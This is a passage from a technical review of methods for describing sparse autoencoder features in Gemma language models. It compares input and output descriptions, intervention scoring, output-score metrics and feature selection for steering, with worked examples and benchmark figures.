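The output test also favours token-based descriptions. The judge is instructed to look for the description's literal words in the steered texts, and a description made from promoted tokens is likely to contain the words that steering produces. As a check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They also preferred VocabProj to MaxAct for describing effects, although VocabProj did somewhat worse than in the automated test.

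Neither token-based method distinguishes promoted from suppressed concepts, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature that lowers the logits of years could get the same label as one that raises them. The test might not catch this mistake, because a suppressing feature promotes years when researchers hold it at a negative value, and the judge then sees texts full of years that match the label. SAE features never have negative activations on their own, so half of the texts in the test show effects that the feature never has in normal use.

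### How often the descriptions agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating texts. In another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in the remaining 13% they had no clear connection.

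In one of their examples, a feature is active in texts about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. The output description alone suggests battles and the input description alone suggests commerce, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

A feature in an MLP dictionary for layer 19 has the input description "references to political events and milestones", while the tokens it promotes relate to days, weeks and weekends. It may help the model date political events, but we couldn't have guessed either description from the other.

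The sample comes from the whole network, so the 41% may not apply to late-layer features. Gemma's tied embeddings also make agreement more likely in early layers, where a feature that identifies the current token appears to promote it as well.

The same overlap may explain a result about features that had seemed never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 such features from Gemma-2-2B, using the tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange and the resulting descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough, as we would expect from features that identify the current token. The method might not work for output features, since a feature that promotes years doesn't need to be active on years. The researchers tried up to about 1,600 prompts per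 feature, and a comparison with random-token prompts would show how many of the features would have activated anyway.

Token-based descriptions take much less computation to produce, even where they are no more accurate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B with MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as with VocabProj and 390 times as much as with TokenChange.

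### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a different test for output descriptions, which they call intervention scoring. It uses passages from ordinary text in which the feature is active:

1. Collect 40 passages and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active.
2. On ten of the passages, increase the feature's activation and record which next tokens gain the most probability. A language model writes a short label from these tokens.
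3. On the other 30, let the model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature increased.
4. Show each continuation to a scoring model and measure how likely it thinks the label is as a description of what the text contains too much of.

The score is:

S = average log P(label | steered text) − average log P(label | normal text)

For example, if the scoring model gives the label "years" a probability of 0.1% after normal text and 1% after steered text, the score is ln 10, about 2.3. A strong enough intervention makes any feature easy to describe, because the model writes the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal intervention strength, measured by how far the intervention moves the next-token distribution.

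At layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE. They also scored higher with their own labels than with labels shuffled between features. Scores were higher in later layers, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to those layers being closer to the output. But the random features had no interpretable effect even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to make a feature's effect interpretable.

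Fuzzing tests a description of a feature's input by having a language model judge whether marks in a text correctly show where the feature is active. At layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Many features that the standard method would leave unexplained therefore had effects that a short label could describe.

The correlation is weak, though, and varies with depth. There is little correlation in early layers, where almost all intervention scores are low. There is also little in layer 41, the last layer, where the case for output descriptions should be clearest. Paulo and colleagues can't explain the low correlation there. Perhaps most features in that layer have effects that are easy to describe, whatever the quality of their input descriptions, but that is a guess. Writing both kinds of description for each feature and comparing them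 on the same task would be a more direct test.

Intervention scoring also can't describe suppression properly, because the labelling model receives only the tokens that gain probability. If we increase a feature that suppresses years after "The bridge opened in", "the" and the names of months might become more likely. The label would then be "months", and the continuations might well support it.

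### What input and output scores measure

The input score that Arad and colleagues gave each Gemma-2 feature measures how far the tokens that activate it are also the tokens it promotes. For the output score, they increased the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature, then took whichever of its 20 most promoted tokens ranked highest in the model's prediction:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

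output score = P with the feature increased − P without the change

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.996. The score is therefore almost entirely the change in one token's probability, which puts features that promote many tokens at a disadvantage. If a feature made the model certain to write a year but spread the probability equally over 150 different years, its output score would be below 0.007.

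The two scores peak at different depths and are rarely both high for the same feature. Arad and colleagues plotted the scores against each other and found that most features scored near zero on at least one. They take this as evidence that most features have either an input role or an output role.

Few features score high on both measures, partly because of how the scores are defined. A token seldom comes directly after itself, so a feature that helps the model predict "hair" will rarely be active on "hair". Its input score will be near zero even if its activating text is easy to describe. For example, a feature active on "her" in "she brushed her" and "she combed her" has a good input description, but its input score is zero if "her" isn't on its list of promoted tokens. The scores separate features that identify the current token from those that promote the next one, but they aren't evidence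 that people would find it hard to describe the text that activates late features.

One exception is a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Forms of "contact" are at the top of its token list, and "lenses" is further down. When Arad and colleagues increased the feature, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly. Another is a feature in layer 3 that has forms of "have" and "has" at the top of its list but made the model write "been". In both cases, the top of the list mostly identifies the current token, while the feature promotes a word that often follows it. Someone who described the layer 18 feature from the first few tokens on its list would get its effect wrong.

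### Choosing features for steering

Steering means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept, so success should depend on a feature's effect rather than on the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues steered with features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and counted how often words from each feature's list appeared in a 20-token continuation. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Features chosen from late layers without using the score averaged about 0.8, so depth accounts for some of the gain.

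This comparison is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is a better test. It pairs concepts with SAE features from two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and combines grades for whether the output contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
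|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original figures. But their own rerun beat those figures before they selected any features, perhaps because they used different instructions or the grading is unstable. Compared with the rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

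Selection also changes which concepts count towards the average, because the filter drops a concept's feature if its output score is low, without replacing it. The results therefore show that the output score can identify features suitable for steering, which is a practical reason to check a feature's effect before using it. They don't show that the score makes it possible to steer towards any given concept.

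### What a list of promoted tokens leaves out

Logit weights don't show when a feature is active, and a project by Parkhamchuk and Payne suggests that this can be hard to guess. They examined Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in a layer 20 SAE for Gemma-2-2B and judged that seven described the activating text even though the feature was about the next token.

One example is feature 11, which a human expert described as anticipating a next token related to applications. When a language model used this description to predict which texts activate the feature, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 85.5% when it used Delphi's input description.

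Parkhamchuk and Payne rightly conclude that this kind of test doesn't reward output descriptions, since it only concerns when the feature is active. But the result also counts against using output descriptions alone. If we could reliably infer when a feature is active from the tokens it promotes, the expert's description should have done much better than 55%. The label that Parkhamchuk and Payne consider wrong was far more useful for predicting activation.

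This result comes from only one feature, and the wording may partly explain it. Across 27 features of all kinds, the experts' descriptions scored 58% on this test and Delphi's scored 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model poorly processed the qualifications that experts added to cover weaker activations.

The choice of test affects the resulting labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that could steer the model and inspect promoted tokens, but it rarely did either because doing so didn't improve its scores. Automated labelling that optimises for predicting activation will tend to produce input descriptions, even for output features.

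Some lists of promoted tokens are also unreadable, like that of the GPT-2 feature that promotes tokens without a leading space. A feature with an unreadable list may still have an effect, because it may work mainly through later layers, for example by directing attention as Liu and Deng describe. Some features, such as those that track a position in the text, have no natural expression in tokens.

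### When an output description is enough

An output description is enough when we already know that a late feature is active and want to know what it does to the prediction, as in an attribution graph for a single prompt. The feature should have clear logit weights on a recognisable set of tokens, and ablating it should change their probabilities in the direction the weights imply. In steering, the researcher chooses when the feature is active, so its usual contexts matter less, but the researcher must still check its effect at the strength used.

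We need both descriptions to predict what a feature will do on new text and to distinguish features that promote the same tokens in different contexts. Suppose a model wrongly writes a year after "The recipe calls for". The output description can help us find a feature that contributed to the mistake, but we need the input description to work out why that feature was active in a recipe.

Suppression features nearly always need to be described by both their effect and the text that activates them. The effect gives the direction of the change in token probabilities, and the activating text shows which predictions the feature corrects. The text examples should include weak activations and cases where no suppressed token follows, since the strongest examples can mislead. For a feature that suppresses years, a good label might be "lowers the probability of all years after 'in', mostly in sports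 reports".
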